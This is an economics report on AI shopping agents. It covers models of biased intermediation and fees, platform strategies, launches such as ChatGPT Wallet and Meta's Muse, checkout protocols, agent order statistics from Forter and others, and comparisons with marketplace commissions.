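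Steering can make the favoured seller's offer better or worse. *A model of biased intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) distinguishes cases where sellers' and consumers' interests conflict from cases where they are congruent. Their interests conflict over price, for example. A seller sure of 100 orders loses $100 by cutting its price by $1, so guaranteed orders make it less willing to cut. Under conflict, the favoured seller offers a worse deal and bias harms consumers. But a one-time improvement to an app costs the same however many people use it, so a seller with guaranteed customers has more reason to pay for it. Under congruence, the favoured seller offers a better deal than its rival, and consumers can end up better off than with unbiased advice. Conflict is more likely for ordinary goods, where merchants compete mainly on price.

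An intermediary can also steer shoppers by making them visit more stores than they need to. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models a single intermediary and two stores, where each shopper is better suited to one of the stores. Each visit takes the shopper time and earns the intermediary money. If the intermediary sends some shoppers to the wrong store first, they go on to the right one and it gets paid twice. Suppose it earns $1 per visit and 100 shoppers would come if it always sent them to the right store. If it misdirects 30% of them, each makes 1.3 visits on average, so it earns more as long as at least 77 still come.

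Hagiu and Jullien add that misdirecting shoppers can push stores to cut their prices, because it changes which customers each store has to win over. The published version, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), keeps this motive and the trade-off between visitors and visits. Charging shoppers a fee reduces the incentive to misdirect them but generally doesn't remove it.

This applies most directly to an operator that sells placement. An operator paid only for completed sales gains nothing from the detour unless the user buys something extra. If an agent buys without showing a shortlist, its operator has no placement to sell, so an operator that depends on placement fees has a reason to keep users choosing for themselves.

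### When the AI is honest

In Guo and colleagues' model, the AI ignores the operator's income and ranks products only by their value to the user minus the price. An assistant shows the user the top two products to choose from, while an agent picks the top product and the user only approves it. The difference matters because users who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, which is always price in the outcomes Guo and colleagues derive.

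Suppose a user values three editing programs at $100, $70 and $40, but counts only 70% of that value when comparing them. Without AI, the user sees the best program at $50 and the basic one at $14. The best seems to offer $20 of benefit ($70 minus $50) and the basic one $14 ($28 minus $14), so the user buys the best and is actually $50 better off ($100 minus $50).

Then an assistant adds the middle program, priced at $22, and competition lowers the best one's price to $46. The assistant correctly ranks the best first and the middle one second. But to the user, the best now seems to offer a gain of $24 after paying and the middle one $27, so the user buys the middle program and is $48 better off. That is $2 less than before, even though the best program became cheaper. An agent would have bought the best program and left the user $54 better off.

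Sellers respond to agents by changing their prices. When users undervalue quality, the seller of the best program has to charge less, and an agent that corrects this lets the price rise. The agent also pushes the price down by bringing in competition from products the platform doesn't carry. Which effect is larger depends on how close the new rival is to the best program.

The model's formulas show this for three programs that cost nothing to supply. The user who values the programs most would pay $200 for the best and $40 for the basic one, and other users would pay proportionally less, spread evenly down to nothing. Users still count 70% of quality when they compare programs themselves. The platform carries two of the three programs, earning a 5% commission on those and nothing on the third. Without AI, it earns the most by carrying the best and basic programs, but with an agent it earns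 more by replacing the basic program with the middle one.

| | Price of the best program | Platform's commission per 100 users | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $59 | $163 | $49 |
| Agent, middle program worth up to $88 | $61 | $181 | $51 |
| Agent, middle program worth up to $152 | $29 | $105 | $75 |

A platform profits from letting an agent reach outside sellers when this adds little competition. If the middle program is nearly as good as the best one, the price of the best program halves and the platform loses more than a third of its commission, while users gain the most. The platform also gains less from an agent if its users already judge quality well. If they took 80% of quality into account, the platform would earn $186 without AI, more than in either agent case.

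With an assistant, a platform that carries the best and basic programs always earns less than it did without AI. A platform that carries the best and middle programs can earn more, because the seller of the middle program may stop trying to sell to users with small budgets and raise its price for the rest. In every case where Guo and colleagues could compare the two designs, the platform's best choice with an agent earned at least as much as its best choice with an assistant.

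Their assumption that a platform earns nothing from outside sales is restrictive. A platform could charge outside merchants for orders its agent sends them, which would make admitting them profitable in more cases. Amazon's Shop Direct service already includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants.

### When the intermediary controls the bids

Some sellers, such as those selling advertising space, take bids instead of fixing prices in advance, and an intermediary can decide which bids reach them. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) models an intermediary that controls every bid the seller receives. The intermediary holds its own auction for the right to choose the bids the seller sees. The winner then submits whichever bids get the item at the lowest price, so any fixed set of auction rules the seller chooses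 works like a single fixed price.

Suppose a rare grinder has one possible buyer, who is equally likely to value it at any amount from $0 to $100. If the seller sells directly, the best price to ask is $50, which earns $25 on average because the buyer accepts half the time. With the intermediary, the seller's best price is still $50. The intermediary then adds $25, and the buyer accepts the $75 total only a quarter of the time. The seller earns $12.50 on average and the intermediary earns $6.25. Together they earn a quarter less than the seller did alone.

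The seller can do much worse when a few buyers are far keener than the rest. In Liu and colleagues' family of examples, if the keenest buyer would pay a little over 27 times as much as the least keen, the seller's best income can fall to 19% of what it would earn directly, while the intermediary gets 38%. They prove that the seller's share can get arbitrarily close to zero, but the proof depends on extreme cases. In the same family, the share falls to 7% only if the keenest buyer would pay over 285 billion times as much as the least keen. With more ordinary differences between buyers, a seller facing similar bidders can keep at least 23% by committing to a well-chosen fixed price.

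Who commits first also affects how much the seller and the intermediary each earn. If everyone knows that the buyer will pay exactly $100, whichever of them first commits to taking $99 leaves the other $1. If neither commits first, both can earn much less than if either did. An agent operator that publishes a standard fee has in effect committed first, and so has a merchant that refuses to negotiate.

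All of this depends on the buyer having no other way to reach the seller, so it describes advertising exchanges, or a future in which agents negotiate most prices, better than it describes a shop whose website anyone can open.

### A platform's four choices

A large shopping platform can refuse to deal with outside agents, admit them, charge them or offer its own agent. Shahidi and colleagues write that if users bring their own agents, the platform saves the cost of running one and takes on less liability, but it learns less about its customers and has fewer chances to steer them. If the platform runs its own agent, they write, it keeps control but pays for the computing, and some customers may stay away because they doubt that the agent will act in their interest.

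Suppose a platform earns $10 in commission and $4 from advertisements when a person browses and buys. An outside agent ignores the advertisements, so its orders bring in only the $10. The platform's own agent earns the full $14 by showing paid placements but costs $2 in computing. For two platforms, the table tracks 100 orders from people who have started using outside agents. The strong platform differs from the weak one in selling things that are hard to find elsewhere.

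| Choice | Income per order | Orders kept, strong platform | Total | Orders kept, weak platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit agents for free | $10 | 70 | $700 | 70 | $700 |
| Charge agents $2 per order | $12 | 60 | $720 | 45 | $540 |
| Block agents | $14 | 60 | $840 | 25 | $350 |
| Block them and run its own | $12 | 75 | $900 | 35 | $420 |

Admitting agents is profitable for a platform that would otherwise lose the customer. In this example, blocking agents is more profitable than admitting them for free only if at least 51 of the 100 people come back and shop for themselves. A platform that also expects agents to bring new customers has even more reason to admit them.

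Charging agents works if the platform's offers are clearly better than the alternatives. An operator with a w of 0.6 that pays $2 per order will send an order to the platform only if that leaves the user at least $3.33 better off than buying elsewhere. A small charge for each page an agent reads is easier to justify. Shahidi and colleagues compare Cloudflare's version to a tax on pollution, because the agents pay for the traffic they cause.

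Blocking agents is profitable when shoppers are more attached to the platform than to the agent, but it also depends on what other platforms do. If they all block agents, agents become less useful and shoppers return. The first platform to admit agents can then take all the agent orders, which tempts weaker platforms to stop blocking. Amazon's refusal to admit Muse and Shopify's decision to admit it fit that pattern. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, concerns whether a platform may legally keep out an agent that a customer has authorised.

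Running its own agent suits a platform that has many loyal customers and can cover the computing cost. An agent that searches only the platform's own catalogue is less useful, so users who want to compare shops may still go elsewhere. If the agent also searches other shops, the platform faces the problem in Guo and colleagues' model, where close substitutes from outside sellers drive down the prices on which the platform earns commission.

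### Whether agents weaken platforms

Shahidi and colleagues make the optimistic case. They start from Ronald Coase's argument that the cost of using markets, such as finding prices, negotiating and checking that people keep their promises, explains much of how the economy is organised. Agents could do this work very cheaply. They could compare every shop, ignore advertising that contains no information, and choose the phone contract that matches how much the user actually calls. They could also negotiate with many sellers at once, starting months ahead, because their time costs so little. Platforms that profit from customers' limited time and attention would then have less to sell. (One of the five authors works at Amazon, which has an interest in the question.)

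Suppose a product costs $100 on a platform that charges the merchant $15, and $90 on the merchant's own site. If finding the lower price takes half an hour, the search is worthwhile only for someone who values their time at less than $20 an hour. An agent can find it for almost nothing, so the platform has to lower its fee to keep the order.

This depends on the merchant charging less on its own site. If the price is $100 everywhere, as in the markets that Edelman and Wright studied, the agent saves nothing by buying direct, and the platform still collects its fee.

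Shahidi and colleagues point to the internet as a precedent. Many economists expected it to make prices for the same goods converge, because it made them so easy to compare, but that largely didn't happen. Where products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because each buyer finds the product that suits them best and is then less willing to switch. Sellers may also make prices harder to compare, and they could charge more to a user whose agent reveals how much that user would pay.

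Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents will strengthen platforms unless someone intervenes. They distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, who deal with both sides and may serve their own interests. Today's platforms are go-betweens, and Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to be too. The established platforms already have the users and the data to train agents, and they can buy or undercut new rivals. Newer companies such as OpenAI have the same ambitions, so agents might still be go-betweens even if these companies replaced the incumbents.

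They expect these agents to have more power than a website does. Someone who has stayed at an Airbnb can book again directly with the owner and avoid the fee, but someone who leaves all bookings to an agent may never see the owner's contact details. An agent also learns its user's tastes over years, which makes it harder to replace. If teaching a new agent would take two hours that the user values at $20 each, the old one could make eight picks that were each $5 worse than the best before switching became worthwhile.

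The lock-in argument is weaker if users can take their history with them, since a new agent could learn a lot from a list of past orders. Kapoor and colleagues support rules that would guarantee users this ability. The steering models also show that a self-interested go-between can still give good advice when it stands to lose a valuable customer, or when sellers with similar costs bid equally for its favour. Kapoor and colleagues consider the objection that merchants may obstruct platforms' agents, but argue that even part of the risk they describe would justify building alternatives. Merchants are already obstructing agents, but this affects independent agents at least as much as Meta's, and a small firm has less to offer a merchant in return for access.

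Their alternative is an "agent advocate" that acts only for the user and runs on the user's device or a private server. They want public funding for computing and open AI models, common standards that let agents work with each other, and rules that stop platforms from blocking agents. They concede that a company selling agent advocates could later give in to the same temptations as a platform. This is a serious difficulty because an agent that takes no money from merchants has to charge its users or find a public sponsor, while competing with free agents that come with apps people already use.

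Both sides want users to be able to bring an independent agent to any shop, but they disagree about how likely that is without regulation. Kapoor and colleagues have the better argument on this point. Easier search mainly hurts shopping platforms whose products people can readily find elsewhere. Users could get some of what those platforms lose through lower prices, but an operator whose users seldom compare agents could keep much of it by charging merchants for the orders that the platforms used to bring them.

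## What agents launched since 2025 have charged and sold

The models of fees and steering assume that agents place orders and that some merchants pay for them. Several large firms have launched buying agents since September 2025 on the terms below. Only OpenAI set a rate, and it dropped the product within months.

| Product | Launched | Charge to merchants | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Instant Checkout | September 2025 | 4% of sales from Shopify merchants | OpenAI dropped it by March 2026 |
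| Checkout in Google's and Microsoft's assistants | By January 2026 | Nothing beyond Shopify's own fees | Few agent orders on the one network with public figures |
| Meta's Muse | September 2026 | Meta plans a fee per completed sale | More than 10 million accounts in six weeks |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet | November 2026 | Nothing for now | Open first to US subscribers on the Pro plan |

### OpenAI's 4% fee

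Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. It let logged-in users in the United States, on free or paid plans, buy products within a ChatGPT conversation. Etsy, a marketplace for small sellers, came first, and more than a million Shopify merchants were due to follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches online shopping payment function for ChatGPT*. The Decoder expected OpenAI to take a cut of purchases to earn money from people on the free plan. Only about one user in twelve paid for ChatGPT by autumn 2026, when it had nearly 100 million paying users and 1.2 billion weekly ones, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

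In January 2026 OpenAI set the fee for Shopify merchants at 4% of each sale, on top of what they already paid Shopify. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT to charge 4% fee for sales* reports that merchants' products appeared by default in assistants that charged nothing, but merchants had to opt in to any assistant that charged. Suppose 1,000 shops use Shopify and 5% of owners ever change the setting. Google's assistant, which charged nothing, would have products from at least 950 of them, and ChatGPT from at most 50. The fee would have made ChatGPT a worse place to shop even if no merchant objected to paying it.

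By March OpenAI had replaced Instant Checkout with a redesigned way to find and compare products. OpenAI said the first version had not given merchants enough flexibility, and let them use their own checkouts instead. Walmart, one of the largest retailers involved, reported that its shoppers completed a purchase inside ChatGPT only about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's website.

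That difference matters far more to a merchant than the fee does. Suppose 100 interested shoppers would place nine $100 orders on the merchant's site but only three in the chat, and each order earns $20 before fees. The merchant would earn $180 from the site and $48 from the chat, after paying $12 in commission. Removing the commission would close only $12 of the $132 gap. Walmart's comparison was not an experiment, though. Unless similar shoppers saw the same products in both places, part of the difference could come from differences in the shoppers or products.

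A retailer's own site also has the customer's address, delivery slots, loyalty points and a basket that already holds other items. Instant Checkout moved the sale off that site, so its failure is weak evidence about agents that buy on the retailer's own site, as Muse does. It is also weak evidence about the 4% rate, which lasted about two months, too short to show how many merchants would have accepted it.

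### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's second attempt, Wallet, requires much less of merchants. It gives the agent a card number that works at the merchant's existing checkout, so the merchant doesn't have to join anything. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, told the broadcaster CNBC that the company wanted to "really focus on merchants and our network partners" first. According to Constantin, CNBC also reported that OpenAI takes no cut for now. To charge a commission later, OpenAI would need contracts, and Wallet was designed to work without them.

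OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet only for users with a US Pro subscription and a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI says it limited availability to learn from early use. For now, it earns money from Wallet only by making a subscription more attractive, and eleven in twelve ChatGPT users don't pay for one.

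OpenAI is also spending money to get its agents accepted. It published a guide that tells businesses how to let ChatGPT agents through their firewalls, and it is working with four fraud-detection firms and with the payment companies Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe. Fraud systems were trained on how people shop, so they may decline or cancel legitimate orders placed by software.

### Meta's Muse

Muse launched on 8 September 2026, and Zuckerberg told analysts that its first weeks were more than twice as large as those of Threads, Meta's rival to X. Osmonbekov reports that purchases exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to ask Stripe, which handles the payments, to raise its credit limits.

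Meta has usually let a new product grow for years before trying to make money from it, but with Muse it took only six weeks to announce a fee on sales. Muse is expensive to run, so its losses grow with its audience until it brings in some income. Meta was also short of cash by its own standards. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other capital projects, more than its operations brought in, and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion.

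Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American who uses its apps. Zuckerberg told investors he expects Muse to bring in more than that per user because of the shopping already taking place. He made this prediction before Meta had charged any merchant, so it is based on the volume of purchases and is little evidence of what merchants will agree to pay.

Data from outside Meta supports Zuckerberg's figure of "over $200". Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, tracks the orders that agents place with the merchants it serves. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), named after the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend, puts the average Muse order between September and November at $229. Order values vary widely, however, and across all the agents Forter tracks they break down as follows.

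| Size of order | Share of agent orders |
|---|---|
| Under $50 | 26% |
| $50 to $200 | 46% |
| $200 to $500 | 18% |
| $500 to $1,000 | 6% |
| Over $1,000 | 4% |

Most orders are well below the average of $237. The tenth of orders above $500 account for at least 29% of spending. A 4% commission would earn an operator at most $2 on the smallest quarter of its orders and more than $20 on the largest tenth. Travel orders average $509 and food delivery orders $119, so the income would depend heavily on what people ask agents to buy.

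### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

In January 2026 neither Google nor Microsoft charged Shopify merchants anything extra for purchases made through its assistant, according to EMARKETER, which noted that both were under less pressure than OpenAI to earn money from their chatbots. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, Fortune asked whether Google could charge enough for purchases in its own chatbot to make up for any income it lost from sending people to shops. Google may earn more from a merchant's search advertising than it could from commissions on that merchant's sales. Payment companies joined both efforts early in the year, including Mastercard, which signed up to Google's new commerce protocol and brought Agent Pay, its system for payments by agents, to Microsoft's Copilot Checkout.

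Charging nothing has not been enough to attract many orders. In the last week of November 2026, Google's agent placed 2% of the agent orders on Forter's network. Its average order over three months was $116, about half that of the other agents. Forter lists six agents, whose shares add up to 100%, and Microsoft's Copilot is not among them.

Amazon has instead relied on its own tools. By 2025 its Rufus assistant was recommending products inside Amazon's shop, and its Buy for Me feature was placing orders on other brands' websites for customers who stayed in Amazon's app. Amazon blocks other companies' agents, even those of OpenAI, in which it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. As an investor, Amazon would gain from a successful ChatGPT agent, but it evidently values its direct relationship with shoppers more than its share of that gain.

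### How agents reach the checkout

Agents can buy through a merchant's ordinary web pages or through a protocol, a shared set of technical rules for exchanging orders. Rival groups of companies back different protocols, which leave merchants with different kinds of control.

| Route | Main backers | How the agent buys | What the merchant controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, Stripe | It opens a checkout session in the merchant's system | Which products it offers, the total price, whether it takes the order |
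| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google | It uses the functions listed in the merchant's public profile | Which functions it opens to agents |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Meta, with Shopify and Walmart | It deals with an agent that works for the merchant | How its own agent answers |
| The shop's own pages | None needed | It browses, fills in the forms and pays, as a person would | Whether to block it |

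ChatGPT was still using the Agentic Commerce Protocol months after Instant Checkout, the product it was built for, ended. Between September and November 2026, ChatGPT orders placed through the protocol made up a quarter of all agent orders on Forter's network. A merchant can use the protocol and still set its own prices and return rules. The Universal Commerce Protocol lets merchants choose which functions to support. A shop could let agents search its catalogue but leave out checkout, so customers would pay on the shop's own site.

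Under the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta is still developing, Muse would talk to an agent that represents the shop instead of reading a list of functions. The shop's agent could answer questions, suggest a matching accessory or offer a discount, giving the merchant more chance to influence the sale than the other protocols do. The user couldn't easily see this conversation, and Muse would decide which discounts and sales pitches to pass on.

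No protocol gives merchants control over whether the agent considers their product in the first place.

So far, most agent orders bypass the protocols. Muse, xAI's Grok and an agent from the startup Instinct all work through shops' own pages, which requires no cooperation from merchants. On Forter's network, orders placed this way rose from 15% of agent orders in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Total agent orders grew sixteenfold over roughly the same period. If the September split held from the start of the month, protocol orders nearly quadrupled while orders through ordinary pages grew about 85 times.

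This makes a commission harder to introduce. Merchants already receive four out of five agent orders without having agreed to pay for them, so Meta will have to persuade them to pay for something they now get for free. Its strongest threat is to have Muse steer users toward shops that pay. Meta's Susan Li expects agents to stop navigating websites "like a human" over time. Ordering through a protocol that Meta helped design would cost less than running an agent that reads every page, and it would give Meta a natural point to collect the fee.

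### Conditions that retailers set

In October 2026 Walmart, which is working with Meta on the new protocol, announced its own terms for AI agents, along with Agent Profiles and an Agent Gateway, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Customers can approve every order or let the agent buy within a limit of $50, $100 or $200. Agents never see the card number. Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) report that Walmart keeps agent orders separate from the ones customers place themselves.

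Under those limits, agents would need the customer's help with many purchases. Based on order sizes on Forter's network, an agent with a $50 limit per order could complete about a quarter of its purchases unaided, and one with a $200 limit could complete about 72%. Orders over $200 include those that would earn an operator the most commission. Walmart's grocery and household orders are probably smaller than the average agent order, so the limits may affect fewer purchases there.

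With separate records, Walmart can also see which customers started using an agent, and whether they then bought more in total or only moved their usual orders to the agent. An operator doesn't see orders that customers place without its agent, so Walmart would know more than the operator about what the agent is worth.

Home Depot, a chain of home improvement shops, cares most about identity. Its chief information officer, Angie Brown, said it will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, PYMNTS reports, and it is in talks with Meta about how Muse should do this. Agents can already sign each request using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol or Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports, so that a shop can check who sent it. If the agent also names the customer, the shop can recognise a returning buyer, apply a loyalty discount and email them directly next time, which helps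 it keep the relationship that Li said merchants fear losing.

Some firms refuse agents entirely. United Airlines said two days before Wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking them, as Constantin reports. None of them was facing a commission from OpenAI. This suggests that some firms care more about fraud, liability or the customer relationship than about what an agent charges, so they may block even an agent that charges them nothing.

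Merchants in general seem resigned to paying something for agent sales. In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 80% expected to pay a fee or commission on them. The figure is better evidence of what merchants expect than of what they would accept, since a merchant could answer yes with a 1% fee in mind and refuse to pay 4%. In a separate survey, only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read.

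### How many orders agents place

The largest figures companies publish about AI and shopping usually include sales only loosely connected to AI. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, estimated that AI and agents "influenced" $3 billion of US online sales on Black Friday 2025, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending*. That is about a quarter of the $11.8 billion in the headline. A sale can count as influenced if AI played any part, so the estimate would include a purchase someone made in the usual way after asking a chatbot one question.

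On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). Five months earlier, Karan Katyal, an executive at the payment company Adyen, had described the industry as barely above zero in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026).

If agents had placed one in 6,150 online orders nationwide on Black Friday, a 4% commission would have earned all the operators together roughly $190,000. Americans spent $13.1 billion online that day, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). At Forter's average of $98 for direct purchases, that is about 134 million orders, of which agents would have placed some 22,000. Those orders would have totaled about $4.7 million at Forter's holiday average of $218 per agent order.

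About one in 200 of Muse's daily users may have bought something through it on Black Friday. Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November, and the same share of the 22,000 orders would be about 11,500. Meta's figures from October imply 2.5 million daily users. The estimate combines three sources that cover different merchants, so it could easily be off by several times. Even if it were ten times too low, 95% of Muse's daily users would have bought nothing through it that day.

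The reported growth in agent orders is large, but it starts from a very small base. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 season. If agents placed one order in 6,150 on its network this year, they placed about one in a million the year before, so almost any launch would have produced a huge multiple. Some of the growth may also come from better detection, since an agent that behaves like a person on a shop's website is hard to spot. Forter, for example, first noticed Muse about two weeks after its launch. Forter also sells fraud screening to merchants and advises them not to block agents, so it benefits if they see agents as important.

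Shopify reported that AI agents sold 3.3 times as much through its merchants as on Black Friday 2025, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan adds that nobody has put a dollar figure on these sales. The gap between 3.3 and 197 is too wide for both companies to be measuring the same thing from the same starting point. Shopify may count sales that began in a chatbot and ended with the customer paying, or its merchants may have had more agent sales to begin with.

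Shopify's merchants sold more than $18 billion over the Black Friday Cyber Monday weekend, up 24%, or about $3.5 billion. *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Nichols, 2026) gives AI part of the credit. If agents placed one order in 6,150 and spent Forter's average on each, their orders were worth $6.5 million, or 0.2% of the increase. AI might have helped by sending people to shops, but purchases by agents could not have made much difference.

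### Which agents get the orders

An existing audience has led to fewer orders than its size would suggest. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and Muse had a little over 10 million accounts in October, but Muse placed about three times as many orders.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23 to 29 November 2026 | Average order over three months | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Shops' own pages |
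| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Shops' own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Shops' own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Shops' own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Universal Commerce Protocol |

Two explanations seem likely. First, ChatGPT can place protocol orders only with merchants that support the protocol, while Muse can try any shop that doesn't block it. Second, people set up Muse to hand over tasks, whereas most people open ChatGPT to ask a question, and few of them had access to its agents that can pay with Wallet. Meta's audience still mattered because the company could offer Muse to WhatsApp users from the start.

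Instinct fits less well with the idea that a firm's existing user base decides how its agent does. It has no large existing product, but it placed a third as many orders as ChatGPT and three times as many as Google's agent. Its share may not last, because order numbers are still so small that a few thousand enthusiastic users can make a visible difference. Even so, it shows that a startup can still enter the market through shops' own pages.

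### Forecasts

Consultancies and banks forecast far more sales through agents than agents have made so far. In 2025 McKinsey projected that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030, and Morgan Stanley estimated $190 billion to $385 billion, or 10% to 20% of US online spending. Both firms have an interest in the subject, since McKinsey sells advice to retailers worried by such forecasts and Morgan Stanley does business with technology companies and their investors.

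For agents to place even a tenth of online orders by late 2030, their share would have to grow about 615-fold, or roughly fivefold every year for four years. Their share of spending would have to grow a little over fourfold a year, because agent orders are larger than average. Forter recorded sixteenfold growth in three months, so the pace isn't impossible. But much of that growth came from Meta introducing Muse to its users, which it can do only once.

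Short-range forecasts of established shopping are much more accurate. Adobe predicted $15.1 billion of online spending for Cyber Monday 2026, about 3% below the actual total of $15.6 billion. Adobe had data from years of Cyber Mondays, whereas forecasts of agent purchases in 2030 rely on a year or so of comparable data at most, and the largest agent in that data is three months old.

### Shoppers that chatbots send to merchants

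Many more people use AI to find a shop and then buy for themselves. Adobe counts visits to US retail sites that begin with a click on a link in an AI tool. On Cyber Monday 2026 these visits were up 91% from a year earlier and 1,373% from two years earlier, so they grew nearly eightfold between 2024 and 2025 and then less than doubled.

In 2025, visits from AI tools were 17% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, and in 2026 they were 72% more likely. They also brought in 35% more revenue per visit in 2025 and 103% more in 2026. The 2026 figures imply that orders from these visits were only about 18% larger than other orders, so most of the extra revenue per visit came from a larger share of visits ending in a purchase.

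A shop's purchase rate can rise without the shop selling more. Suppose 100 people visit a shop to look for a coffee grinder and four buy one, a rate of 4%. The next year, they all ask a chatbot first. Half learn that the grinder is too big for their kitchen and never visit. Of the 50 who still visit, the same four buy. The rate doubles to 8%, but the shop still sells four grinders. Adobe's other findings fit this account. AI visitors spent 94% longer on the site and were 51% less likely to leave at once, as one would expect of people who had already decided they were interested.

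For an operator, these referrals compete with purchase commissions as a way to earn money from the same customers. A merchant that receives a ready buyer through a free link has less reason to pay a commission to have an agent place the order. The commission would cover only that last step, and Walmart's experience with Instant Checkout suggests that customers can be more likely to complete it on the retailer's own site.

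### Whether the sales were extra

It is hard to tell how many sales were incremental, because the published figures come from people who chose to use AI, and they differ from other shoppers. Heavy AI shoppers expected to spend 46% more than average on Black Friday 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026), and nearly half bought more items than the year before. But people planning to spend a lot have more reason to ask for help, so they may have set the larger budget before using AI.

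Amazon made the strongest claim about extra sales, telling investors in October 2025 that Rufus was on track to add more than $10 billion a year in sales and that customers who used it on a shopping trip were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The 60% figure has the same weakness as Adobe's, since people ask about a product when they are already thinking of buying it. The $10 billion figure could be sound if Amazon withheld Rufus from a random group of customers and compared their spending with that of other customers. Amazon is well placed to run such a test, but outsiders can't judge the estimate without the details. Even a careful estimate might include sales that Amazon took from other shops.

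Meta could run a similar test on Muse. For three months, it could block the agent from buying at one merchant for 10,000 randomly chosen users and leave it available to another 10,000. The merchant would count every order from both groups, including those placed without Muse. Suppose the users with access place 400 orders through Muse and 600 directly, while the blocked users place 900 directly. Then only 100 of the 400 Muse orders were extra. If each order earns $20 before fees, the merchant could pay at most $5 per Muse order without losing money. Meta would have to publish a result that might weaken its case for charging more, so merchants that keep separate records of agent orders, as Walmart does, may learn the answer first.

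## What intermediaries already charge and what an agent fee would bring in

Meta has announced a fee on Muse's sales but not the rate. Merchants will compare that fee with what they already pay other companies, which ranges from about 3% of a sale for taking a card payment to more than half for selling through Amazon, including delivery and advertising.

### What merchants pay now

| Charge | Rate | What the money buys |
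|---|---|---|
| Card processing at Shopify's usual rate | 2.9% plus $0.30 | Taking the payment |
| Amazon's payments to websites that link to it | 1% to 10% | A visitor who goes on to buy |
| OpenAI's Instant Checkout (ended) | 4% | An order placed in ChatGPT, with card processing extra |
| Etsy | 6.5% | A sale on its marketplace |
| TikTok Shop | 8% | A sale inside the app |
| Walmart's marketplace | 6% to 15% | A sale on Walmart's site |
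| Amazon's referral fee | 15% on most products | A sale on Amazon's site, with delivery and advertising extra |
| Google Play | 10% to 20%, plus 5% if Google takes the payment | A sale of digital goods in an Android app |
| Apple's App Store in the EU | 26%, or 20% if another company takes the payment | A sale of digital goods in an iPhone app |

Amazon's price list, *Pricing*, sets referral fees of 8% for computers, 15% for kitchen goods and 45% for accessories to Amazon's own devices. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* gives the rates for Etsy, TikTok Shop and Walmart, and Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* gives the card rate. The figure for affiliate links, which earn a website money when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys, is the least reliable. It comes from Marginal Revolution's *I was curious, so I asked*, an economics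 blog post that reproduces an AI model's answer without its citations.

On a $200 coffee grinder, Amazon's referral fee is $30. If the merchant sold the same grinder on its own site through an agent that charged 4%, it would pay the agent's operator $8 and the card processor $6.10. The agent could charge almost 12% before these two fees together exceeded Amazon's referral fee alone. This comparison applies if the buyer would otherwise have gone to Amazon. If the buyer would have come to the merchant's site anyway, the merchant would have paid only the $6.10 card fee, so the whole agent fee is an extra expense.

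Most Amazon sellers pay much more than the referral fee. According to Marketplace Pulse, a typical seller with $1 million in yearly sales pays about $150,000 in referral fees and another $100,000 to $150,000 for advertising. The same sales through ChatGPT would have cost about $69,000, including card processing. Many sellers also pay Amazon another 20% to 35% of sales to store, pack and ship their goods, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue*. A merchant selling through an agent has to pay for delivery too, so the fairest comparison leaves out these costs.

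Amazon's 15% fee stayed the same for more than a decade, but its total share of sellers' sales rose from a third in 2016 to more than half by 2022 (Fortune, 2025). The increase came from higher delivery charges and from advertising, which sellers need because paid listings fill most of the best space on the screen. An agent operator could also increase its share without raising its fee by selling places on its shortlist.

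Amazon's accounts suggest a somewhat lower take rate. In 2025 Amazon earned $172 billion from commissions, delivery and other services to sellers, and $69 billion from advertising. Marketplace Pulse estimates sellers' total sales at $575 billion, so sellers paid about 30% of their sales for services and at most 12% for advertising, since some advertisers were not sellers. The figure of more than 50% comes from a sample of sellers, who may use Amazon's warehouses more than most.

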